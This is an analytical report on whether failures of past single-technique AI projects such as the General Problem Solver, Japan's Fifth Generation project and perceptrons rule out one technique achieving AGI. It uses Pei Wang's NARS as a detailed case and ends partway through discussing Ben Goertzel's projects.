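# Do the failures of past single-technique AI projects rule out a single technique achieving AGI?

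## What is the argument, and what does it mean by a single technique?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that could handle problems in all or nearly all domains, rather than a fixed list of tasks like an ordinary program. People who want to build AGI disagree about how many methods it will require. Some expect to need separate methods for vision, planning, language and so on, with a great deal of engineering to make them work together. Others hope that one method, based on one theory, could produce most of what we call intelligence.

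The record looks bad for the second group. The General Problem Solver treated all problem solving as search, Japan's Fifth Generation project bet on logical inference running in parallel, and neither produced a general intelligence. Many people drew a lesson from this, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Ambitious projects have tried to get all or most of intelligence out of a single technique, and they failed.
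2. Intelligence is very complex.
3. Therefore no single technique can achieve AGI.

As written, the conclusion does not follow, because the argument depends on two unstated assumptions. Premise 1 covers only the techniques people have tried, so extending it to every possible technique assumes that the failed projects were a fair sample of what a single technique can do. Premise 2 supports the conclusion only if complex behaviour needs an equally complex mechanism.

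### Wang's reply

Pei Wang challenges both assumptions in one paragraph of *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*. Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, presented the paper at a workshop in May 2006 and published it the following year. He has a stake in the question because NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is his own attempt to build general intelligence out of one kind of reasoning. By his count, the work was already more than two decades old.

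He accepts that the projects failed and that intelligence is complex, but he objects that the failures may come from the aims or techniques the designers chose. If heuristic search was the wrong technique, its failure is weak evidence about techniques that work quite differently.

Wang has a particular aim in mind. He takes intelligence to be one principle, the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, and he thinks a single technique is much more likely to realise a principle than to realise a collection of independent capabilities. That is plausible, but it narrows what he is defending. Someone who wants a machine with a long list of separate human skills could agree with him and still expect to need many techniques.

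His other argument concerns the environment. A system that uses only one technique can still behave in very complicated ways if its environment is complicated. This idea is best known from Herbert Simon's ant, whose winding path reflects the beach it walks on. Complex behaviour therefore doesn't require a complex system to produce it. However, this shows only that a single technique can produce complicated behaviour, not that the behaviour would be intelligent.

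Wang thinks it is too early to decide between one technique and many, and claims only that the single-technique route is "not as obviously wrong as many people currently believe". He doesn't offer a proof that one technique will suffice, and he doesn't need one to defend the right to keep trying.

### What counts as AGI

Part of the disagreement is about the target. Even the "general" in the name has no settled meaning. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he last updated in February 2026, separates four readings:

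- The machine can solve all problems. Critics of the field use this one; according to Wang, no AGI researcher has ever proposed it as a goal.
- It can solve all problems that humans can solve. This is the intuitive and widely accepted reading, and the one on which large language models look like the right path.
- It can solve all computable problems. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, fits here. The definition is exact, but nobody can run AIXI, because it is itself uncomputable.
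- It can try to solve all problems that it can represent. Wang puts NARS here, and reports the complaint that the reading is vague and unintuitive.

These set very different standards. A machine that must solve whatever humans can solve has to match people across the board, while one that need only *try* may be slow, ignorant and often wrong, provided it can take on unfamiliar problems and learn from what happens. In 2007, Wang and Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, asked for "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", a standard that depends heavily on the words "potential" and "proper experience". It is easier for a single technique to meet than human-level performance.

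Wang also sorts projects by what they copy from human intelligence: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the capability to solve particular hard problems, a set of cognitive functions, or a general principle. In *Objective and Strategy*, a page for his AGI course, he calls it a common mistake to see these as different paths to the same goal. They are different goals, and the best way to reach one is usually a poor way to reach another.

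The functional view is still current. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes AGI through a catalogue of cognitive abilities, which under learning alone include forming concepts, associating events that occur together, learning from reward and punishment, and learning by watching others. The catalogue describes what the machine has to do and leaves open how many processes do it, though anyone who reads it as a list of parts will expect many techniques. Wang (2021) argues in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* that a cognitive function need not be built as an independent process just because people can recognise it and describe it coherently.

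The dispute about single techniques requires only a broad definition of AGI as a machine that can handle problems across all or nearly all domains. Anyone whose argument also requires human-level performance has to add that as a separate condition.

### Three ways to put a mind together

Wang distinguishes three overall strategies and assigns each its own characteristic difficulty.

A hybrid approach first develops each function with whatever theory and technique suits it, then connects the functions. Wang gives IBM's Watson as an example. Passing data between modules is easy, but because the modules are based on different theories, it is hard to get them to interpret the data consistently in a wide range of situations.

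An integrated approach starts from an overall architecture and designs modules to fit it, still using various techniques within them. The designer has to decide where one cognitive function ends and the next begins, specify each function, and coordinate them.

A unified approach builds a core system from a single technique and extends it step by step, so making the parts compatible takes little extra work. Its success depends on whether the core technique is versatile enough to be extended all the way to AGI, which the sceptic doubts.

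(In the 2006 paper Wang had not yet pulled the hybrid and integrated strategies apart, and he uses "integrative" loosely for both.)

His case for the unified approach is partly about engineering. When a unified system misbehaves, its builders can use a common theory to work out which part is at fault, which the builders of a hybrid system can't do. If the unified system ultimately fails to cover the field, they still learn how far its technique reaches. This last argument is the most persuasive, since it would hold even if the approach turned out to be wrong. We would also want the earlier failures to show clearly what each technique could and could not do.

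### NARS as a worked case

NARS is a useful example because Wang has explained in detail how one technique is supposed to produce many abilities. The system runs in real time on a fixed amount of processing power and has to accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. It is called "non-axiomatic" because it treats no belief as certain.

Its basic statement links two terms with an arrow. "Swan → white thing" means that swans are a special case of white things. A known swan that is also white counts as evidence for the statement, and a known swan that is not white counts against it. (Shared general properties count too: anything true of white things in general that also holds of swans is evidence in favour.) Write w⁺ for the amount of favourable evidence and w for the total. Every statement then carries two numbers:

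frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + 1)

Suppose the system knows of four swans and three are white. The frequency is 3/4, or 0.75, and the confidence is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. With forty swans, thirty of them white, the frequency is still 0.75 but the confidence rises to 40/41, about 0.98. The frequency is the share of the evidence so far that is positive, and the confidence indicates how well that share would hold up against new evidence. The 1 in the confidence formula is a conventional value for the amount of future evidence against which the system weighs what it already has. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) writes it as a constant k, which usually equals 1.

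Now the inference. NARS takes two statements that share a term, M, and draws a conclusion about the other two terms, S and P. Where M sits in the premises determines which kind of reasoning results. Wang illustrates this with a bird called Tweety, giving every input a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9:

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | Example | Confidence of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
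| Deduction | M → P, S → M | S → P | Birds are animals and robins are birds, so robins are animals | 0.81 |
| Induction | M → P, M → S | S → P | Tweety is yellow and Tweety is a robin, so robins are yellow | 0.45 |
| Abduction | P → M, S → M | S → P | Goldfinches are yellow and Tweety is yellow, so Tweety is a goldfinch | 0.45 |

The idea of getting induction and abduction by swapping a premise of a deduction with its conclusion comes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Wang added the arithmetic. For deduction, the new frequency is the product of the two frequencies, and the new confidence is the product of both frequencies and both confidences, so here 0.9 × 0.9 gives 0.81. A further deductive step, from Tweety being a robin to Tweety being an animal, lowers the confidence to 0.73. Induction and abduction give lower confidence because a single bird counts as at most one case, and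 one full case would give a confidence of only 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. Both forms are invalid in traditional logic, but NARS can build on their conclusions as long as it keeps track of how weak they are.

The system also needs a way to revise its conclusions. Suppose someone tells it that Tweety is not an animal, with frequency 0 and confidence 0.9. By the confidence formula, 0.9 corresponds to 9 units of evidence, all negative, and the earlier conclusion's confidence of 0.73 corresponds to about 2.7 units, all positive. Pooling them gives 11.7 units, of which 2.7 are positive, so the frequency becomes 0.23 and the confidence 0.92, the figures Wang reports. After further steps, the contradiction also lowers the frequency of "birds are animals", one of the original inputs, to 0.93.

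Each step here is both reasoning, because it draws a conclusion from premises, and learning, because it changes the system's memory. No separate learning procedure ran. This is the sort of thing Wang means when he calls a system unified, and the claim seems fair for reasoning and learning.

Wang then extends the core in stages. He adds sets, similarities and relations to basic reasoning, then statements about other statements, and finally events, actions and goals. When he introduces "if S then P", he reuses the same three patterns with the new arrow, and each uses the truth calculation of its older counterpart. *DriftScript* (2026) describes the current logic in nine layers, from simple inheritance up to self-monitoring. The upper layers also needed new rules for variables, time and goals, although Wang justifies those rules by the same notion of evidence.

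One part of NARS's design, choosing what to work on, is not inference. The system has far more to process than it has time for, so it gives each concept, task and belief a priority. At each step it picks items at random, favouring those with high priority, and when memory fills up it drops those with the lowest. The inference rules never change, but the order in which NARS applies them depends on everything it has experienced, so it may reach different answers to the same question by different routes on two occasions. This is a concrete example of Wang's remark about complicated environments, since the variety comes from the system's experience.

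### Why plugging in tools does not make it a toolbox

Wang intended NARS to use other tools alongside its own reasoning. Cameras, robot arms and other programs can plug into it, and he wants the system to prefer a suitable tool when one is available. This sounds like the mix of techniques he was arguing against.

Wang answers that the core handles every tool in the same way. NARS treats a tool as an operation with conditions that must hold beforehand and results that tend to follow. It learns both from experience, as it learns anything else. When it judges that an operation would serve a goal, it issues a command, waits, and checks whether the goal was achieved. The tools don't need any way to interpret each other, because only the core interprets what they do. A tool is also useless to the system without the core, whereas the core's design doesn't depend on any particular tool. For the same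 reason, Wang treats senses, natural language, special hardware and even interaction with other systems as optional additions.

This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but it limits which abilities can be credited to the system. If a vision program recognises the faces and NARS only decides when to call it, then recognising faces is the vision program's ability, not NARS's. A defender of the single technique who treats the tools as external when judging whether the system is unified must also exclude their abilities when judging whether it is general.

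### What NARS has done so far

In 2006 Wang reported that the first three stages were mostly finished and expected to complete the last one, on actions and goals, within a few years. In 2021 he still called NARS an ongoing project. The second edition of his book on the logic of NARS came out in 2025, and the announcement of a *NARS Workshop* (2025) that August described the goal as building thinking machines and several related projects as under development.

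The way NARS handles goals still has gaps. Xu, who also works at Temple, shows that earlier NARS practice had no proper way to represent avoidance. The convention was to write "avoid being hurt" as a goal of bringing about "not hurt". For example, a system might believe that pressing a button is generally followed by no hurt (frequency 0.9), but that pressing it while a light is on is followed by hurt (frequency 0.7). It should not press the button, at least when the light is on. But it infers that pressing is a means to "not hurt", and because 0.9 is higher than 0.7, it may press even when the light is on. Xu fixes this by treating things to be avoided as a separate category, "anti-goals", and checks the new rules on four minimal cases. Finding and fixing the fault suggests that the theory is precise enough for its errors to be located, which was one of the advantages Wang claimed for it,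 but this is a very elementary fault to still be fixing in July 2026.

NARS has produced respectable but small results on actual tasks. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) had five learning systems, including a practical implementation of NARS called OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), balance a pole on a moving cart. They then swapped the left and right controls, and later swapped them back. All five systems did much worse after the first swap. Only ONA performed about as well after the controls returned to normal as it had at the start, which suggests that it had kept what it first learned. The comparison has weaknesses. ONA had five runs while most of the other systems had thirty, and the experimenters divided its measurements into coarse bands by hand and gave it an extra "do nothing" action. Two of the other systems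 also reached the success criterion faster after each swap than before it, so they had some ability to adapt.

*Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning* (Beikmohammadi and Magnusson, 2023) compares ONA with tabular Q-learning, a basic method that uses rewards to learn a table of how good each action is in each situation. The comparison used seven small tasks, with ten runs of 100,000 steps each. ONA did better on the versions of FrozenLake, including one where slippery ice often sends the player sideways, and worse on CliffWalking, Taxi and FlappyBird. The paper describes the two methods as comparable on average and notes that ONA needed less tuning. The result is encouraging for a reasoning system, but tabular Q-learning is not a strong baseline.

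The original plan has changed most visibly in how NARS handles language. In 2006 Wang expected NARS to learn natural languages through its own general learning mechanism. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) instead propose that a large language model translate English into NARS's formal language, and that NARS then do the reasoning. Their benchmark holds 1,000 logic problems that take one to nine steps to solve. They kept a problem only if ONA, an implementation of NARS, gave the correct answer, so ONA's perfect agreement with the benchmark's answers is a result of the selection. The language model they have trained so far chooses between "true", "false" and "uncertain" and does not yet produce the translations.

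In applied work, NARS has mostly been used alongside other techniques. Wang gives examples in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, listing projects with Cisco and with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, including a system that warns drivers of collisions. He has himself classed his team's applied projects as hybrids.

NARS has therefore not reached AGI in the sense of a machine that can cope with nearly all domains. If AGI only means a system that will *try* any problem it can represent, NARS arguably qualifies by design, but mostly because that definition requires so little in performance. Wang's project has not had the success that would settle the argument in his favour, but it does show that a unified design is coherent and can be extended to some degree.

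### Single at which level?

NARS also shows that whether a system counts as a single technique depends on the level at which one describes it. NARS has one principle, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its inference rules are a family, with separate truth calculations for deduction, induction, abduction, revision and several others. Its architecture has a memory, input channels, buffers, an inference engine and a scheme for allocating attention. After running for a year, it would also contain many beliefs and skills that no designer wrote, and a finished product might add a camera and a dozen outside programs.

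Whether a system uses a single technique depends on how finely it is described. Any system, even a hybrid of very different methods, counts as one technique if it is described as "a program that maps inputs to outputs". In a detailed enough description, even a plain search program uses several, because it needs separate procedures to generate moves, compare them and recognise success. Anyone free to choose the level of description after seeing the result can therefore make the sceptic's conclusion true or false.

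This has already caused disagreement about Soar, a long-running cognitive architecture (a general design for a mind) that Allen Newell began and John Laird carried on. Florka, in the 2023 conference abstract *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes it as a single-principle system that turned into a multiple-principle one. This is reasonable, because early Soar had one learning mechanism, called chunking, which turns solved problems into new rules, and later versions added reinforcement learning and two other kinds of learning. Yet Wang uses early Soar as an example of the *integrated* approach, because rules did the routine work while chunking did the learning. Neither has the facts wrong, but Florka seems to be counting principles and ways of learning, while Wang seems to be looking at how the work is divided between functions.

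Wang admits that his own classification is coarse too. The unified column of his table of AGI projects includes NARS and AIXI, but also systems as different as Cyc, whose builders set out to write down at least a million common-sense facts by hand, and ChatGPT, which is based on a large neural network trained on text.

In this report, a technique is single if one theory explains what the system is doing and the system learns or infers by one rule. This definition fits the failed projects, since the General Problem Solver and the Fifth Generation project were both bets on a method, with a theory of why it should work. A definition that counted "be rational" as a technique would be too broad, because that is not specific enough to bet on. One that looked at the contents of a trained system would be too narrow, because no technique would stay single once it had learned something.

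A family of rules counts as one rule if they all follow from the same definition, as the rules of NARS follow from its definition of evidence. NARS's scheme for allocating attention is a harder case. It comes from the same theory but is not an inference rule, so a strict judge could mark NARS down for it. A technique can use stored knowledge, learned skills and plugged-in tools and still be single, but an ability that a tool provides is not evidence of what the technique can do.

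## Why did the earlier single-technique projects fail?

By that definition, the early neural networks were also single-technique projects, like the General Problem Solver and the Fifth Generation project. Whether their failures are evidence about AGI depends on why they failed, and there are four broad possibilities. A project may have been aiming at something other than AGI. It may have used a poor technique when a better one would have worked. It may have run short of resources, such as computing power, data, money or time. The fourth possibility, and the only one that supports the sceptic's conclusion, is that the job needed several methods and the project had only one.

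### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They wanted to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular subject, so that one program could work on many subjects. They also wanted the program to model human thinking, so they compared its steps with what people said aloud while working on the same problems.

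The method is means-ends analysis. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, it needs a set of states, operators that turn one state into another, a procedure for finding differences between the current state and the goal, and a table that links each difference to operators that might reduce it.

Suppose a monkey is standing by the door of a room. Some bananas hang from the ceiling, out of reach, and there is a box in the corner. GPS would proceed roughly like this:

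1. The goal is to have the bananas in the monkey's hand, and the hand is empty. The table connects this difference with the operator "grab".
2. Grabbing only works if the monkey is on the box and the box is under the bananas. The box is in the wrong place, and the table connects this difference with "push".
3. Pushing only works if the monkey is next to the box. It is by the door, so the table suggests "walk".
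4. Nothing stands in the way of walking. The monkey walks to the box and pushes it under the bananas. It is still on the floor, a difference that calls for "climb", and then it can grab the bananas.

GPS works backwards from what is missing, so it considers only actions that seem relevant. It also has some protection against looping. In a short logic proof traced in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, it rejects one subgoal because that subgoal is no easier than a goal it already has.

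George Ernst and Newell published the fullest test of GPS in 1969, in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*. They gave it eleven kinds of task: the monkey puzzle, missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, a father and his sons crossing a river, a three-coin puzzle, measuring water with jugs, completing a series of letters, parsing sentences, symbolic integration, proving theorems in logic, and the bridges of Königsberg. (The last has no solution, so GPS could only search and give up.) This was an impressive range for one program in the 1960s, but Ernst and Newell were trying to widen the range of problems rather than make them harder, and all of these were small. GPS could do simple integrals, while James Slagle's program SAINT, which only did integration, had solved 84 out of 86 university-level problems by 1961.

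One reason GPS didn't grow from puzzles into something more powerful was the size of the search. With four possible actions at each step, there are 256 sequences of four actions, but about a trillion sequences of twenty. Means-ends analysis helps only if reducing the difference between the current state and the goal leads toward the solution, and sometimes it doesn't. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Halfway through, a missionary and a cannibal both have to row back, which increases the difference.

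GPS's other big problem was that people did much of the work in advance. For every new task, someone had to choose the states, the operators and the differences, and decide which differences mattered most. GPS could not find a good description of a problem by itself. Most of the difficulty is gone once someone has decided that the monkey's world consists of three locations and four actions.

GPS also did not learn. Anderson (1993), a psychologist reviewing the tradition that Newell and Simon began, argues that research on human problem solving would have achieved more if it had drawn on learning theory. He still defends means-ends analysis as the main way people organise their problem solving. His complaint is that learning was missing, which is the closest that the history of GPS comes to supporting the sceptic. Newell's later architecture, Soar, added a learning mechanism to problem solving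 by search.

The failure of GPS shows fairly clearly that heuristic search on hand-written descriptions was not enough, but it doesn't show that the problem was relying on a single technique. A system that needs to learn might need a second method alongside search, or a different single method that learns from the start, as Wang intends NARS to do.

### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, after three years of preparation and more than a hundred committee meetings. A new institute, ICOT, carried it out. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. The yearly figures in JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) start at 0.4 billion yen in 1982 and reach 7.2 billion in 1991.

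The technique was logic programming. The programmer states facts and rules, and the machine draws conclusions from them, so the programmer doesn't have to write out each step of a calculation. For example, given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can work out that Ann is Cara's grandparent. ICOT's researchers wanted to develop software that reasons with large stores of knowledge and hardware with many processors running at once, and they hoped logic programming would link the two.

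They measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one application of a rule. Kazunori Ueda, who designed the core of the project's parallel language, gives the figures for the main machines in *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages", 2018).

| Machine | Year | Processors | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | 1983 | 1 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II | 1986 | 1 | 330,000 |
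| Multi-PSI | 1988 | 64 | 5 million |
| PIM/m | 1992 | 256 | 200 million |

The last two ran a different language from the first two, so the speeds are not strictly comparable. Another version of the final machine had 512 processors. The researchers also wrote a full operating system, about 200,000 lines long, in their own logic language.

The original target was a prototype with about a thousand processors that could make between 100 million and a billion inferences per second. The processor count fell short, but by Ueda's figure the speed was within that range. Koichi Furukawa, another of the project's leaders, gives a lower estimate in an overview reprinted in Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993). His comparison with future machines implies about 200,000 inferences per second for each processor, or about 50 million for the 256-processor machine and 100 million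 for the 512-processor one. By either estimate, the engineers came close to their target.

#### Was AGI the aim?

The Fifth Generation project apparently did not aim for AGI, and nobody promised a machine that could cope with nearly any domain. Furukawa describes the objective as computers capable of "knowledge information processing" that would overcome the technical limits of conventional machines, and lists applications including circuit design, theorem proving, genetics and legal reasoning. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987), Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed ICOT, presents the project as a source of basic technologies for future information systems, including machine translation. In 1983, a visiting AI researcher asked who at ICOT was working on common sense and was told that no one was.

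Even Wang, who uses the project as one of his two examples, says only that it assumed parallel inference could solve "many AI problems". Failure at this narrower aim would be a good reason to think a single technique would also fail at AGI, if the project had failed in the relevant way. To see whether it did, we should look at what its critics complained about.

#### What the evaluators said

ICOT held an evaluation workshop in 1992. We should expect the reviews to be kind, because the overseas presenters had done collaborative research with the project, as Uchida and Fuchi explain in *Preface*. We should expect the same of *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), a set of personal reflections in *Communications of the ACM* whose nine contributors include Fuchi, Furukawa and Ueda. The criticisms in both sources are therefore more informative than the praise.

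Ehud Shapiro, whose language Concurrent Prolog had influenced the project, thought it had reached its technological goals. But he and other supporters had hoped to see logic programming proved superior "beyond doubt" and on its way to commercial use, and neither happened. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) says the applications showed the approach to be practical but not better than the alternatives. He blames this partly on the short time left for applications once the hardware and software were ready, but more on the artificial setting in which the applications were developed. He thinks the people who need an application should develop it.

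Critics of the Fifth Generation project most often blamed its hardware. Tick (1992) reports in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign researchers considered the abstract vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Haridi and Sundström say in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that the field had clearly moved from dedicated to general-purpose machines since 1985 and ICOT was not flexible enough to follow. ICOT's software needed its own special computers, so few people elsewhere could run it. A two-year follow-on project had to move the software to ordinary Unix machines.

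They also say the project could not maximise both scientific and industrial results, because the ministry set it up with ten years and mostly temporary staff on loan from computer companies. They say the technical results still surpassed expectations, though they regard the project as unfinished.

In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Clark (1992) thinks that Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT would almost certainly not have started without the FGCS project, or would have had much less money. He also writes of the need to convince "a skeptical world" that the project's achievements were real, so its reputation was already poor by the time it ended.

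Most of these criticisms would apply equally to a project that had run a dozen techniques on special hardware that ordinary chips then overtook. None of them is that intelligence needs more than one technique.

#### One technique or two?

One criticism does concern the reliance on a single technique. The project began with Prolog, a logic language that answers questions by trying rules in order and backing up when one fails. Furukawa reports that Prolog had a serious inherent problem because it could not express many processes running at the same time. In December 1984 Ueda devised Guarded Horn Clauses, a language in which each process waits until it has enough data, then picks one applicable rule and never backs up to try another. This language suited parallel machines well and became the core of KL1, the language used on the later machines.

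However, a system that never goes back on a choice loses Prolog's built-in search. Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, considers KL1 too low-level for most users and too high-level to be the bottom layer of the system. He also doubts that it was still logic programming in the original sense, because in practice its users thought about what the processes did and ignored the logic. In Ueda's diagrams of the project, logic programming at first fills the whole gap between knowledge processing and parallel hardware. By 1993, the gap has two layers, with logic programming on the knowledge side and concurrent logic programming on the hardware side.

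The problem Warren describes is a badly chosen language, and his solution was to choose a better one, a single larger language. His group in Bristol had already built such a language, Andorra-I, which combined Prolog's abilities with the essential part of KL1. A sceptic could reasonably say that one technique turned out to be too few, but Warren's remedy still used a single language.

Ueda thinks no overall verdict is possible, because a large project can be judged on many scales, from academic to economic, and there is almost no way to compare it with alternatives that nobody carried out. Even after twenty-five years, he thinks it is too early to judge the academic value of the project's concepts. Ueda took part in the project and may be biased, but he is right about the missing comparison, because nobody spent another 54 billion yen on the same aims with a different technique.

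We know something about what faster hardware would have done. In 2016 Ueda's group revived a program that translates KL1 into ordinary code, and found that one modern processor core ran KL1 code ten times faster than ten cores had twenty years earlier, a hundredfold gain per core. No general intelligence has come out of KL1 as a result, though hardly anyone has tried to build one with it.

### The perceptron and its return

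Neural networks are the most useful of the three cases because people dismissed the technique and later found out what had been wrong with it.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the perceptron, a simple model of a nerve cell, in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold and "no" otherwise. The learning rule adds the inputs to the weights when the perceptron wrongly outputs "no", subtracts them when it wrongly outputs "yes", and leaves the weights alone when the output is correct. If some set of weights can separate the two classes, this rule will find one after a finite number of corrections.

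Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I, had a grid of 400 light sensors and learned to tell simple shapes and letters apart. After a demonstration in 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the invention to lead to a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. So the project's publicity was about something like AGI, but the actual work was on pattern recognition.

#### What Minsky and Papert proved

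Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed these devices in *Perceptrons*, a book of 1969. The standard illustration of their results is a function called exclusive or, or XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. To compute XOR, a perceptron has to satisfy four conditions:

- Neither input on, answer "no": 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on, answer "yes": a > t
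- Only the second on, answer "yes": b > t
- Both on, answer "no": a + b ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights will work, however much training or computing power is used.

Minsky and Papert's theorems covered more than XOR. Rosenblatt's perceptrons had a fixed layer of detectors, each connected to part of the image, in front of the unit that learned. Minsky and Papert showed that a perceptron can decide whether the number of active points in an image is odd (XOR is the two-point version) only if at least one detector is connected to the whole image. They also showed that to decide whether a figure is all in one piece, a perceptron needs detectors connected to more and more points as the image grows. Both requirements remove the simplicity that made the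 perceptron attractive.

A network can compute XOR with one more layer of units. One unit turns on if at least one input is on, and another turns on if both are. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first, which gives the right answer in all four cases. People knew at the time that layered networks could do this, but they lacked a good way to train one. The perceptron rule only works if the right answer for a unit is known, and nobody has specified the right answer for a unit in the middle. Minsky and Papert judged that the extension to many layers would turn out to be sterile, but they did not prove this, and it was wrong.

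Support for neural networks declined around the same time. The book was only part of the reason, though people often blame it. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy in the 1990s, found that much of the interest and money had already moved to symbolic AI, and that the book helped make the shift look final. Rosenblatt, the field's best-known advocate, died in a boating accident in 1971. Some researchers carried on, but with much less attention.

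#### Backpropagation, and a second wait

The missing method was backpropagation. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth response, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It runs an example through the network and measures the error, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much each weight contributed. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Paul Werbos described how to use this for neural networks in his 1974 thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

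This dealt with the problem of training the middle layers, but success was uneven at first. By 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a network with about 60,000 adjustable weights on 60,000 examples, and it could read handwritten digits very accurately. On many other tasks, rival methods did as well or better with the data then available, and during the 2000s many researchers again regarded neural networks as a dead end.

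Then in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in ImageNet, a competition to name the objects in photographs. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeCun's network, and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

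AlexNet still learned by backpropagation, and its basic layout came from LeCun's work in the 1980s and 1990s. Its designers added some newer tricks, including a unit that trains faster and a way of randomly switching units off to stop the network memorising its examples. These tricks contributed to AlexNet's success, but they would have achieved little without the data and computing power.

The perceptron's history therefore contains two failures with different causes. Up to the 1980s, the main problem was the technique, because a single trainable layer can't compute XOR. Between 1986 and 2012, the learning rule was basically sound and the main problem was a lack of resources. Researchers solved these problems by adding layers, finding a better learning rule and then waiting for bigger computers, rather than by adding search, logic or some other method to do what the network could not.

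Rosenblatt's own technique never recovered; backpropagation is a different learning rule from the perceptron's. But someone who had concluded in 1969 that learning by adjusting weights was finished would have been mistaken, and the argument against single techniques is much broader than that conclusion. AlexNet shows that people misjudged what one technique could do, but it only labelled photographs, so it does not show whether one technique can do everything.

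### Sorting the causes

| Project | Aim | Technique | Resources | Singleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | General problem solving, tested on small tasks | Search relied on hand-made descriptions and did not learn | Small computers, though search grows too fast for bigger ones to help much | Unclear: learning was missing, but might have come from a better single method |
| Fifth Generation | Computers for processing knowledge; AGI was not a stated goal | The parallel language gave up built-in search | Plenty of money, little time for applications, special hardware that ordinary chips overtook | Unclear: the proposed remedy was another single language |
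| Perceptron, to 1986 | Pattern recognition, with far bigger public claims | One trainable layer could not compute XOR | Small machines, but this was secondary | Little sign: more layers and a new rule solved it |
| Neural networks, 1986 to 2012 | Mostly recognition tasks | Largely sound | Too little data and computing power | Little sign: scale and refinements solved it |

Some of these explanations are better supported than others. The XOR result is a proof, so we can be certain that the single-layer perceptron was at fault. We can be almost as sure that a lack of data and computing power limited systems in the later period, because performance improved once researchers supplied both. Researchers never made a comparable fix to GPS or the Fifth Generation project. For those, we have only participants' opinions and a list of what was missing, and this evidence fits more than one explanation.

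To show that these projects failed because they used a single technique, we would want to run something like an experiment, keeping the aim and budget the same, adding a second technique, and seeing whether the project succeeds. Nobody did this with GPS or the Fifth Generation project. But other people built systems out of many techniques, sometimes with a lot of money, and those who argue against single techniques usually leave these systems out.

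### Projects that combined techniques

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran its Strategic Computing programme from 1983 to 1993, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. DARPA's programme cost about a billion dollars, more than twice as much as Japan's. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount the history of DARPA's programme in *Strategic Computing* (2002).

DARPA's plan was structured like a pyramid. Better chips and parallel computers formed the base. The middle layer consisted of separate lines of work on vision, speech, natural language and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). Three military applications at the top would combine all of this: a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. This was a hybrid approach in Wang's classification.

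The programme supported advances in parallel computing and speech recognition. The vehicle followed a road by itself for about a kilometre, at walking pace, in a 1985 demonstration, but it remained far from anything the Army could use. The programme as a whole never produced the machine intelligence its planners had described.

Roland and Shiman attribute much of the failure to problems connecting the project's parts. The plan assumed that advances at each level would arrive in time for the level above, and they often didn't. The managers also disagreed about whether technology or applications should lead. The leadership changed several times, and in the late 1980s a new director who had little faith in AI cut its funding heavily. Wang cites their book to support his claim that the hardest part of combining techniques is organising the modules into a whole.

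This gives Wang limited support. Strategic Computing wasn't aiming at AGI in the broad sense either, since its applications were three specific military jobs. Its problems with management and timing are also little evidence about whether several techniques could work together under better conditions.

Ben Goertzel's projects are a closer comparison, because AGI was their explicit goal. His company Webmind tried to build a thinking machine from many interacting software agents and had over a hundred staff at its height, including Wang. It closed in 2001 after the dot-com crash. Goertzel then started Novamente, a smaller company with a simplified design, and in 2008 he released part of its code as the open-source project OpenCog.

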